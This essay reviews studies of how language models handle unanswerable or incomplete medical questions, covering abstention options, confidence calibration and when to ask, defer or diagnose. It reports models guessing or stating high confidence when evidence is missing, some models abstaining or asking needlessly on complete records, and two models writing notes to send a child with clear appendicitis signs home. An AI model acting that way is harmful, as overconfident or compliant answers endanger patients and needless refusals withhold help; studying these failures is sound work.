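The safety instructions reduced the average from about 70% to 48% on both question sets. They helped every model, but four of the five still chose a wrong option on more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

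### "None of the Above" and "I don't know"

The wording of the option matters too. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on MedMCQA, MedQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of questions about what the doctor should do next in real cases. It replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and left up to four wrong options.

On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Averaged over all 17 models, these three responses ranked in the same order on each question set. Even when the only alternative was a wrong answer, the models asked for assistance 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

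Some preference for "None of the Above" is reasonable because it is true of these questions, while an admission of ignorance could be inaccurate for a model that has ruled out every option. But the models were shown only one of the three wordings at a time, so GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer on roughly a quarter of the JAMA cases because the option not to answer was worded differently.

Guo and colleagues also told the models to pick "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain to decide, offering both options together. The models chose "I don't know" on only 5–9% of the questions in each set and a wrong answer on 52–71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

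According to the paper's abstract, merely offering "I don't know" as an option also increases wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed. With the option available, GPT-5.2's error rate when answering directly rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step, the rate fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions per set, so a change of 3 points amounts to 12 questions, and the sampling involved some randomness.

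Guo and colleagues also report that the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate, which they call the "humility deficit", grows with model size. But this gap can widen even when larger models abstain more often. For example, a small model with 30% accuracy and 20% abstention would have a gap of 10 points, while a large one with 90% accuracy and 50% abstention would have a gap of 40. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o (50% compared with 30%), and all four Gemma 3 models abstained less often than random choice would.

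### Abstention and the length of the shortlist

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, kept the correct answer and removed information from the question instead. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 1,000 questions each from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private set of clinical reasoning questions. Each question comes in four versions:

- the original
- the original with an added option to abstain
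- the question without its most important clue, which GPT-4.1 mini identified and deleted
- the question without the clue and with the option to abstain

Machcha and colleagues measured statistical uncertainty by the length of the shortlist from conformal prediction, with a target of 90%, and compared the average length with how often the model abstained. The table shows six models on AMBOSS, answering directly and without solved examples:

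| Model | Shortlist, original | Shortlist, option added | Shortlist, clue removed | Shortlist, both changes | Abstained, full question | Abstained, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 14% | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0.4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
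| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0% | 0% |

Longer shortlists generally went with more abstention and lower accuracy, so Machcha and colleagues propose using shortlist length to signal when a model should abstain. Without the clue, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% and its shortlist grew by almost one option, yet it never abstained when allowed to. Because its probabilities did reflect the missing information, software could use the shortlist's length to decide when to withhold the model's answer.

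The instructions may partly explain why GPT-4.1 tended to answer rather than abstain. The model was told that one option was correct and that it should try its best to select it.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an option to abstain raises uncertainty far more than a missing clue. That is true of the median model, but not of Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in the table. The comparison is also uneven because the added option can itself appear on the shortlist. When GPT-4o mini was told to reason step by step, adding the option increased its average shortlist by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71 options, as it would if the shortlist contained every option both times.

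Larger models did not abstain more reliably. On questions without the clue, Qwen 2.5 abstained 10% of the time with 0.5 billion parameters, 45% with 7 billion and 21% with 14 billion. Step-by-step reasoning and solved examples made little difference on average.

Qwen3 8B was an exception. After it saw four solved examples, its abstention rate rose from 11% to 29% on questions without the clue and fell from 8% to 6% on complete ones. The examples for the incomplete questions came from a pool in which abstaining was the right answer about a quarter of the time, so the model may have learned from them when to abstain.

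### Why models guess

*No One Size Fits All* (2026) summarises the argument of Kalai and colleagues (2025) that models hallucinate because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a typical exam, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. Even a blind guess among four options therefore earns 0.25 points on average, more than abstaining does.

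A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering is better than abstaining if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the penalty is one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of nine points raises that threshold to 90%.

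Guo and colleagues instead blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can train models to comply with a request even when the evidence is incomplete. The two explanations are compatible, because human feedback also rewards guessing if the people who compare replies prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance.

The models abstained more when told in the safety instructions that abstaining was better than guessing, which fits both explanations. But neither Guo and colleagues nor Handler and colleagues retrained a model with different rewards, so their results cannot show how much of the problem comes from incentives. A model may also fail to recognise that it lacks an answer, which a better scoring rule alone would not fix.

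### Whether the altered questions resemble clinical uncertainty

Doctors rarely face a list of options that are all wrong. More often, the available information does not yet establish the right diagnosis. A model may also treat an altered exam question as a request for the best option listed, which would be sensible in a normal exam.

Handler and colleagues provide evidence for this objection, because they tested the same five models on open-ended requests. They used 861 HealthBench conversations and 191 requests that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often the models gave advice when they should have asked for details, expressed doubt, sent the patient to urgent care or refused:

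| Model | HealthBench, basic | HealthBench, safety | Provoking requests, basic | Provoking requests, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

The models rank very differently here than on exam questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least cautious on the exams but the most cautious on the provoking requests. With basic instructions, MedQA's rank correlation was 0.2 with HealthBench and −0.1 with the provoking requests. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but someone who chose a chatbot by its caution on altered exams could easily choose the wrong one.

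The open-ended results confirm that the problem exists outside exams. It was worst when a patient left out important details and nothing in the message suggested danger. The models then answered without asking for more information 73–96% of the time. They did much better when the message suggested a possible emergency, failing to recommend urgent care 5–36% of the time.

The HealthBench averages understate this failure because 250 of the 861 conversations contained enough information for a direct answer, so answering them could not count as premature closure. Without them, the average with basic instructions rises from 30% to about 42%.

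Other design choices may have made the models look less cautious. The basic instructions included a request for a "clear, direct" response. Any direct answer to a vague, low-risk question also counted as a failure if the model did not ask for details, even if the answer included advice to see a doctor. For the main results, GPT-5.4 judged the replies, including its own, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it.

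Some of the provoking requests test obedience more than uncertainty. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes under both sets of instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

Machcha and colleagues removed a clue from the question, which is closer to what happens in a clinic. Human reviewers examined 49 of these questions and judged that an expert would abstain on 38. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues report this as a precision of 71%, but random abstention would average 78%, the share of questions on which reviewers judged that an expert would abstain. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the models abstained on the right questions.

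In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors and language models graded written answers to unaltered questions and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The doctors abstained more often as the questions became harder, but the two models whose grades were closest to theirs never abstained.

A test reported by The Decoder also let newer models answer "I don't know" on 200 real radiology cases. It covered 16 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Muse Spark 1.1, and its score combined accuracy with stated confidence. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best model scored 758. This gap could come from wrong diagnoses as well as from a failure to admit doubt.

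### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on questions with no correct option, but it would be useless. A fair test therefore also needs answerable questions that offer the same option to abstain. Handler and colleagues included such questions, whereas Guo and colleagues offered an abstention option only when it was the right choice.

In four of the five models that Handler and colleagues tested, the safety instructions lowered accuracy on intact questions by an average of 1 percentage point and reduced wrong choices on unanswerable ones by about 18 points. At those rates, if 10 of every 100 questions have no right option, the instructions prevent 1.8 wrong answers and lose 0.9 right ones. If preventing a wrong answer matters as much as losing a right one, the instructions are worthwhile once more than about 5% of questions are unanswerable.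 Grok 3, the fifth model, improved most on the unanswerable questions but also lost the most accuracy on the intact ones.

The safety instructions did not make the models noticeably more evasive in open-ended conversations with enough information. The models asked for details or referred the patient elsewhere 3.5% of the time on average, with or without the instructions.

Qwen 2.5 7B abstained too often. On complete AMBOSS questions, it abstained 37% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 45% to 34%. If its other answers stayed the same, about 11 of every 37 abstentions replaced a correct answer. The much smaller Qwen3 0.6B abstained on 37% of complete questions and 36% of those without the important clue, so missing information did not make it abstain more often.

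### Training a model to recognise missing evidence

Instructions that allow a model not to answer leave it to decide when evidence is insufficient. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to compare hospital notes with official diagnostic criteria. The researchers call a diagnosis uncertain if the notes lack the evidence the criteria require. The resulting system, ConfiDx, gives a diagnosis, states whether the evidence is sufficient and explains both judgements.

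Zhou and colleagues took 24,367 notes on 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. A group of language-model agents marked the evidence for each diagnosis, and the researchers hid part of that evidence in half of the notes. Medical experts checked that this did not change the diagnosis. The researchers then used 17,057 notes to train four open models with 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and the medical model Med42.

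In one example, a patient had acute liver failure. The criteria for that diagnosis require that the patient had no earlier cirrhosis, but the notes did not establish this. The original Llama 3.1 diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis and classified the evidence as sufficient. After training, it gave the right diagnosis and identified the missing information.

Before training, the best of the four models recognised only 5.7% of the incomplete notes. The table shows the results after training, as a range for the first test and as averages over the four models for the others:

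| Test notes | Incomplete notes recognised | F1 score | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same diseases | 59–66% | 0.64–0.71 | about 20–25% |
| Second hospital | 50% | 0.57 | about 25% |
| Same hospital, six new diseases | 47% | 0.50 | about 42% |

The last column is an estimate from the other two. Half of the notes in each test were complete, so if a model flags a share $r$ of the incomplete notes and a share $f$ of the complete ones, its F1 score is $2r/(1+r+f)$, which can be solved for $f$.

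These estimates suggest that ConfiDx is not as robust on new diseases as Zhou and colleagues describe. The trained models flagged 47% of the incomplete notes and about 42% of the complete ones, so a warning gave a doctor little indication of whether evidence was missing. The warnings were more useful on the second hospital's notes, which covered diseases from the training set. A hospital would therefore probably need training examples for every disease it wanted to cover.

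The system might not need many training notes. When researchers kept only 10% of them and repeated those to restore the original volume, it still recognised 53% of incomplete notes. Without the repetition, it recognised only 15%, so longer training on the same notes accounted for much of the gain.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with larger models on 20 published case reports, this time supplying the diagnosis and its criteria. GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45–65% of the reports, compared with 80–90% for the ConfiDx models. Each report accounts for 5 percentage points, and all five larger models are now old.

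Software created the gaps in the training notes by hiding evidence, so the models may have learned to spot gaps that look different from those a busy doctor leaves. *KnowGuard* bases the decision to abstain on external medical evidence instead of the model's assessment of itself.

Recognising that evidence is missing is also easier than identifying what is missing. On diseases from its training set, ConfiDx correctly explained what was missing only 21–25% of the time, up from an average of about 2% before training. A doctor who saw its warning would often still have to work out which test or detail to look for.

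## Deciding, asking or deferring when patient information is missing

A chatbot could ask the patient for missing evidence or pass the case to a clinician, whereas ConfiDx only warns that evidence is missing. Tests with a single option to abstain record both responses the same way, so Yang and Wu (2026) gave models a separate option for each in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*.

### A blinded test with three choices

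Yang and Wu took 50 cases from DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patients whose records consist of answers to standard questions. They made four versions of each case, containing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the patient's answers, which produced 200 records. For each record, the model was given a list of possible diseases and could make a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician.

The test was blinded, meaning that the instructions did not indicate how much of the patient's record was hidden, or whether any of it was. A list of unused questions would have revealed this, so the model saw the list only after choosing to ask. It then picked one question, received the answer from the record, and had to diagnose or defer without asking again.

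| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred | Asked about complete records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the models chose differently on 137 of the 200 records. The most common disagreement was Qwen asking for more information while the other two diagnosed. Qwen asked on about 80% of the records that contained a quarter of the answers, and still asked on about half of the complete ones. The other models rarely asked when the record was complete, so Qwen needed much more evidence before diagnosing. Its questions about complete records were not clearly mistakes, because Qwen could not determine that a record was complete, and a doctor might also have wanted another test.

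The results do not show which model chose best. DDXPlus gives the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action, and Yang and Wu report diagnostic accuracy only for Qwen. They also ran GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning switched off and left the other two models on default settings, which may explain some of the differences.

### The value of one more answer

Qwen produced questions about 105 of the incomplete records. Yang and Wu tested whether these questions were useful by repeating the last step with a question drawn at random from the same list.

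Qwen gave a diagnosis in 71 of the 105 cases (68%) after asking its own question, compared with 60 (57%) after a random one. The difference is inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval just excludes zero but a paired test gives *p* = 0.052. With its own questions, Qwen made more correct diagnoses (46 compared with 40) but also more wrong ones (25 compared with 20), so the share that were correct hardly changed (65% compared with 67%).

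In 24 of the 105 cases, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome than the random one 16 times and a worse outcome 16 times, if a correct diagnosis counts as better than deferring and deferring as better than a wrong diagnosis.

Qwen was more accurate when it diagnosed immediately than when it asked first. The published totals imply that 32 of its 37 immediate diagnoses were right (86%), compared with 46 of the 71 it made after asking (65%). The cases it asked about were probably harder, and one answer was often not enough to settle them.

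### Errors avoided and correct diagnoses lost

Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 records with only two choices, to diagnose or to abstain:

| Outcome for Qwen | Two choices | Three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked with nothing left to reveal | – | 25 |
| Accuracy of the diagnoses made | 77% | 72% |

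With the third choice available, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. On these figures, offering that choice would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis did more than 13 times as much harm as leaving a correct one to a clinician.

The net figures result from larger changes in both directions. When Qwen had three choices instead of two, 14 of the 32 records it had diagnosed wrongly ended in a correct diagnosis or a deferral, but 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses were lost. Another 15 records moved from abstention to a diagnosis, though the paper is inconsistent about whether all 15 diagnoses were correct.

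The best result was on the complete records, where wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two out of 50. But half of those records ended with a request that nobody could answer, so Qwen avoided errors partly by not reaching a decision. On the 150 incomplete records, where asking was supposed to help, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28, and 25 of those 28 came after Qwen had asked a question. Qwen could still have deferred after receiving the answer, so it apparently failed to detect when the evidence was insufficient.

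### Using confidence to decide when to ask

MediQ, an earlier benchmark that Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues published in 2024, gives a model an incomplete case and lets it request more details about the patient. According to Yang and Wu, models became less accurate when researchers simply prompted them to ask questions. A system can instead ask while its confidence score is low and answer once the score is high enough. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) cites MediQ as evidence that better confidence estimates can make this kind of diagnosis more accurate.

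This approach works only if confidence rises as useful evidence arrives. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* tested this in January 2026 with 583 cases from DDXPlus, MedQA and MediTOD, a set of medical interviews. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 made an open-ended diagnosis after seeing about 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each case. The researchers then compared 27 confidence measures with the models' accuracy at each level.

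Accuracy rose steadily as the models saw more of the case. The table shows how closely average confidence followed it, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

| Model and measure | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, stated confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1, semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1, perplexity | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

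Stated confidence followed accuracy most consistently, but each correlation rests on only six points, and confidence can correlate highly with accuracy without matching it. If a model's confidence rose from 90% to 95% while its accuracy rose from 10% to 60%, the correlation could still be perfect. Stated confidence was also much weaker at separating right from wrong diagnoses, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.68 on DDXPlus and MediTOD.

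Sampling a model's answer repeatedly can fail to reveal that evidence is missing. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training text. Their agreement then shows which diagnosis the model tends to give, not whether the patient has said enough to justify one.

The researchers therefore developed MedConf, which checks a diagnosis against a list of expected symptoms:

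1. The model makes a provisional diagnosis.
2. Software retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical sources.
3. The model turns them into a list of symptoms and rates the importance of each.
4. It marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said.
5. It uses these marks to state a confidence from 0 to 100.

In the paper's example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever fits, but several decisive signs are missing, so the confidence is only 30. MedConf's AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, which was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the best other measure for each combination of model and dataset.

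The researchers also used four of the measures to control consultations with simulated patients. The system kept asking until its confidence passed a preset threshold:

| Confidence measure | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

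The system that used token probability stopped too soon because the probability was high early on. A higher threshold would have made it keep asking questions for longer, so its low accuracy may be due as much to the threshold as to the measure. MedConf had shorter conversations than the system that used stated confidence and was just as accurate, but both were wrong about nearly two-thirds of the patients.

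### Whether confidence follows the evidence for one patient

An average can follow the evidence even if the confidence for individual patients does not. Li and colleagues tested the individual case by showing models different parts of the same patient's record. They estimated the chance of success $p(x)$ from the evidence $x$ as the share of ten sampled answers that were right. The confidence $c(x)$ should be close to this number, and it should change by the same amount when the evidence changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$:

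$$c(x_2) - c(x_1) \approx p(x_2) - p(x_1)$$

Calibrated confidence does not always show when more information would help. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with only a patient's history and 100% of the time when it also has a biopsy result. A constant confidence of 60% matches its average success across the two cases, but it gives no reason to order the biopsy. The mean squared error between confidence and success rate is 0.16, all of it because the confidence does not change with the evidence.

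To obtain a confidence before the model answers, the researchers ask it to choose between "A" (answer now) and "S" (seek more information), and take the probability of "A". Their method, SuffiCE, trains the model to match this probability to its success rate on many partial versions of each case. The table shows a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, as assessed by Qwen 3.5 9B:

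| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The X-ray suggests a blockage, but only the biopsy confirms the cause. Before training, the model was almost certain from the start. After training, it was still overconfident without the biopsy, but its confidence rose sharply once the biopsy was available.

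Li and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.8 27B, which often asked questions in the three-choice experiment even when the record was complete. Before training, the model was underconfident on all three of their datasets, which fits that behavior, although the two studies used different instructions. Training raised its AUROC on MedQA from 0.74 to 0.83.

Confidence still tracked changes in the evidence less well. For the same model on MedQA, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.36 for stated confidence, 0.41 for the untrained probability of "A" and 0.49 after training. Confidence that rises by the same amount whenever evidence arrives does not improve this correlation. The measure is therefore much stricter than the one behind the correlations close to 1 in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, and closer to what a system needs when deciding whether to ask a particular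 patient another question.

The training also needs local data. When the researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B on MedQA and tested it on hospital records, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. Success was more common on the hospital records than on MedQA, so the trained model was too cautious there.

### Overconfidence when something is missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lower their stated confidence when information is incomplete. They gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions with increasingly strong warnings, the strongest of which said the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis. Accuracy and confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% without a warning to 80% with the strongest one, and GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 90%.

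The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings were the only change, and the questions still contained everything needed to answer them, so a model that ignored a false warning and stayed equally confident was arguably right.

In their second experiment, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Four of the models gave these results:

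| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |

The paper's figures for the fifth model, Llama 3 8B, do not add up. GPT-5 abstained least often of the four in the table, but its average confidence was 12 points lower than on the intact questions, so its stated confidence conveyed some doubt that its choices did not. About 62% of its answers were wrong and given with confidence below the researchers' threshold for high confidence, about 80%. A filter at that threshold would catch those errors, but it would probably also reject many correct answers to intact questions, where GPT-5's confidence averaged only 81%.

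No patient details were missing in the study, although its title refers to missing clinical information, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used more accurate wording, offering "None of the other answers is correct" when the answer was missing and "There is not enough information to answer this question" when the context was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 chose these options on 82 of 100 questions in one condition and 80 in the other.

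That is far better than Claude Opus 4.7's result on altered MedQA questions. The newer model may be better at noticing gaps, but its instructions also said that one option indicated a missing answer or missing information, which may have prompted it to look for a problem.

### Detecting a vague question

Unlike stated confidence and repeated sampling, the classifier that Liu and colleagues trained to detect vague questions doesn't require the model to answer first. It computes a score between 0 and 1 from the model's activations at the last token of the question. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks for clarification.

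The classifier separated clear exam questions from vague rewrites of them with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on the two exams it was trained on and 0.89 to 1.00 on a third. Semantic entropy scored only 0.45 to 0.62 and took 10 to 26 seconds per question, while the classifier added almost no delay.

The reported gain in accuracy from asking for clarification is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would work in practice. The researchers simulated clarification by replacing each flagged question with its original version, but real users may be unable to supply the missing detail. The test also contained only vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well, without ever wasting a user's time on a question that was already clear.

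In the paper's example, a user asks what to use for a red, itchy rash on the arm. The score is 0.82, so the system asks for the user's age, the duration of the rash, other symptoms, medical history, medicines and recent exposures. When the user replies that the rash appeared after using a new scented lotion, the score falls to 0.39 and the model answers. The lotion was the deciding fact, but the system could not identify which of its six requests mattered.

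### Finding the unclear words and the next question

A more precise request would point to the words that cause the uncertainty. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) describes a method for finding them. A language model marks ambiguous phrases, writes possible meanings for each, and answers the question under every combination of meanings. The software then groups the answers and calculates how much clarifying each phrase reduces the entropy.

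Suppose a patient says their phlegm is "pretty dark". If half the model's answers assume thick, infected phlegm and the other half assume blood, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If clarifying that phrase leaves only one answer, the entropy drops to zero, so the phrase accounts for all the uncertainty. When several phrases interact, the method calculates each phrase's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all combinations of the others.

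Lee and colleagues' method picked out the phrase "pretty dark" in a MediTOD interview, where the doctor's next question was about blood. On AmbigQA, a set of general questions, the method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for semantic entropy. The medical results in the main paper are individual examples, so they do not show how often the method would pick the right phrase in a consultation.

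Sometimes a patient's words are clear but an important fact is missing. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) uses medical texts to choose the next question. It represents uncertainty with Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a set of diseases without dividing it among them. For a patient with a sore throat and cough, the system might assign 0.3 to "flu", 0.2 to "flu or COVID" and 0.5 to "allergy, flu or COVID". The 0.5 represents evidence that does not yet distinguish between the three.

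To decide whether to stop, the system divides the belief in each set equally among its members. Flu gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.17, or 0.57, COVID gets 0.27 and allergy gets 0.17. If the stopping threshold is 0.8, the system asks another question. It estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty and may ask about loss of smell, which points to COVID. If no disease reaches the threshold within the allowed number of turns, the system abstains. According to the paper, this method outperformed strong baselines on medical and legal questions in fewer turns.

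### Tidy records and patients' own words

DDXPlus makes asking unusually easy. Each record contains fixed questions, such as "Have you noticed a wheezing sound when you exhale?", with answers such as "Yes". A patient might say "my chest whistles at night", or not mention it. In Yang and Wu's test, the model also chose from a list of questions that all had an answer in the record, and the right diagnosis was always among the listed diseases. A chatbot talking to a patient has to think of the question, phrase it clearly, and interpret the reply.

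The other datasets are closer to real conversation in only some respects. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* describes the MediTOD interviews as real-world dialogues, but according to Lee and colleagues they are simulations in which physicians played both parts. Liu and colleagues used a language model to generate their vague questions. Li and colleagues used real emergency admissions, but hospital staff wrote the text, and the model only had to choose between four abdominal diseases.

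*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* tested the effect of adding one or two reworded exchanges that contained no new information. Llama 3.1's stated confidence for the same patient varied by an average of 48% of its mean, compared with 15% for token probability and 12% for MedConf. Patients often repeat themselves in different words, so a system that relies on stated confidence could stop asking questions even though it has received no new information.

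Patients also hedge. "I think I had a fever" could mean they felt hot but had no thermometer, or they do not remember. DDXPlus would record a plain "yes" or "no". *INFOGATHERER* can preserve the patient's doubt by assigning part of the belief to "fever" and leaving the rest undecided. But a language model still has to estimate how much doubt the words express.

Removing facts from an exam question does not always create a realistic information gap. One example in *INFOGATHERER* is a question about the normal pressures in the right ventricle of the heart. The hidden facts include another pressure reading from the same patient. But the normal values are the same for any adult, so the best response is to answer without asking for the hidden facts.
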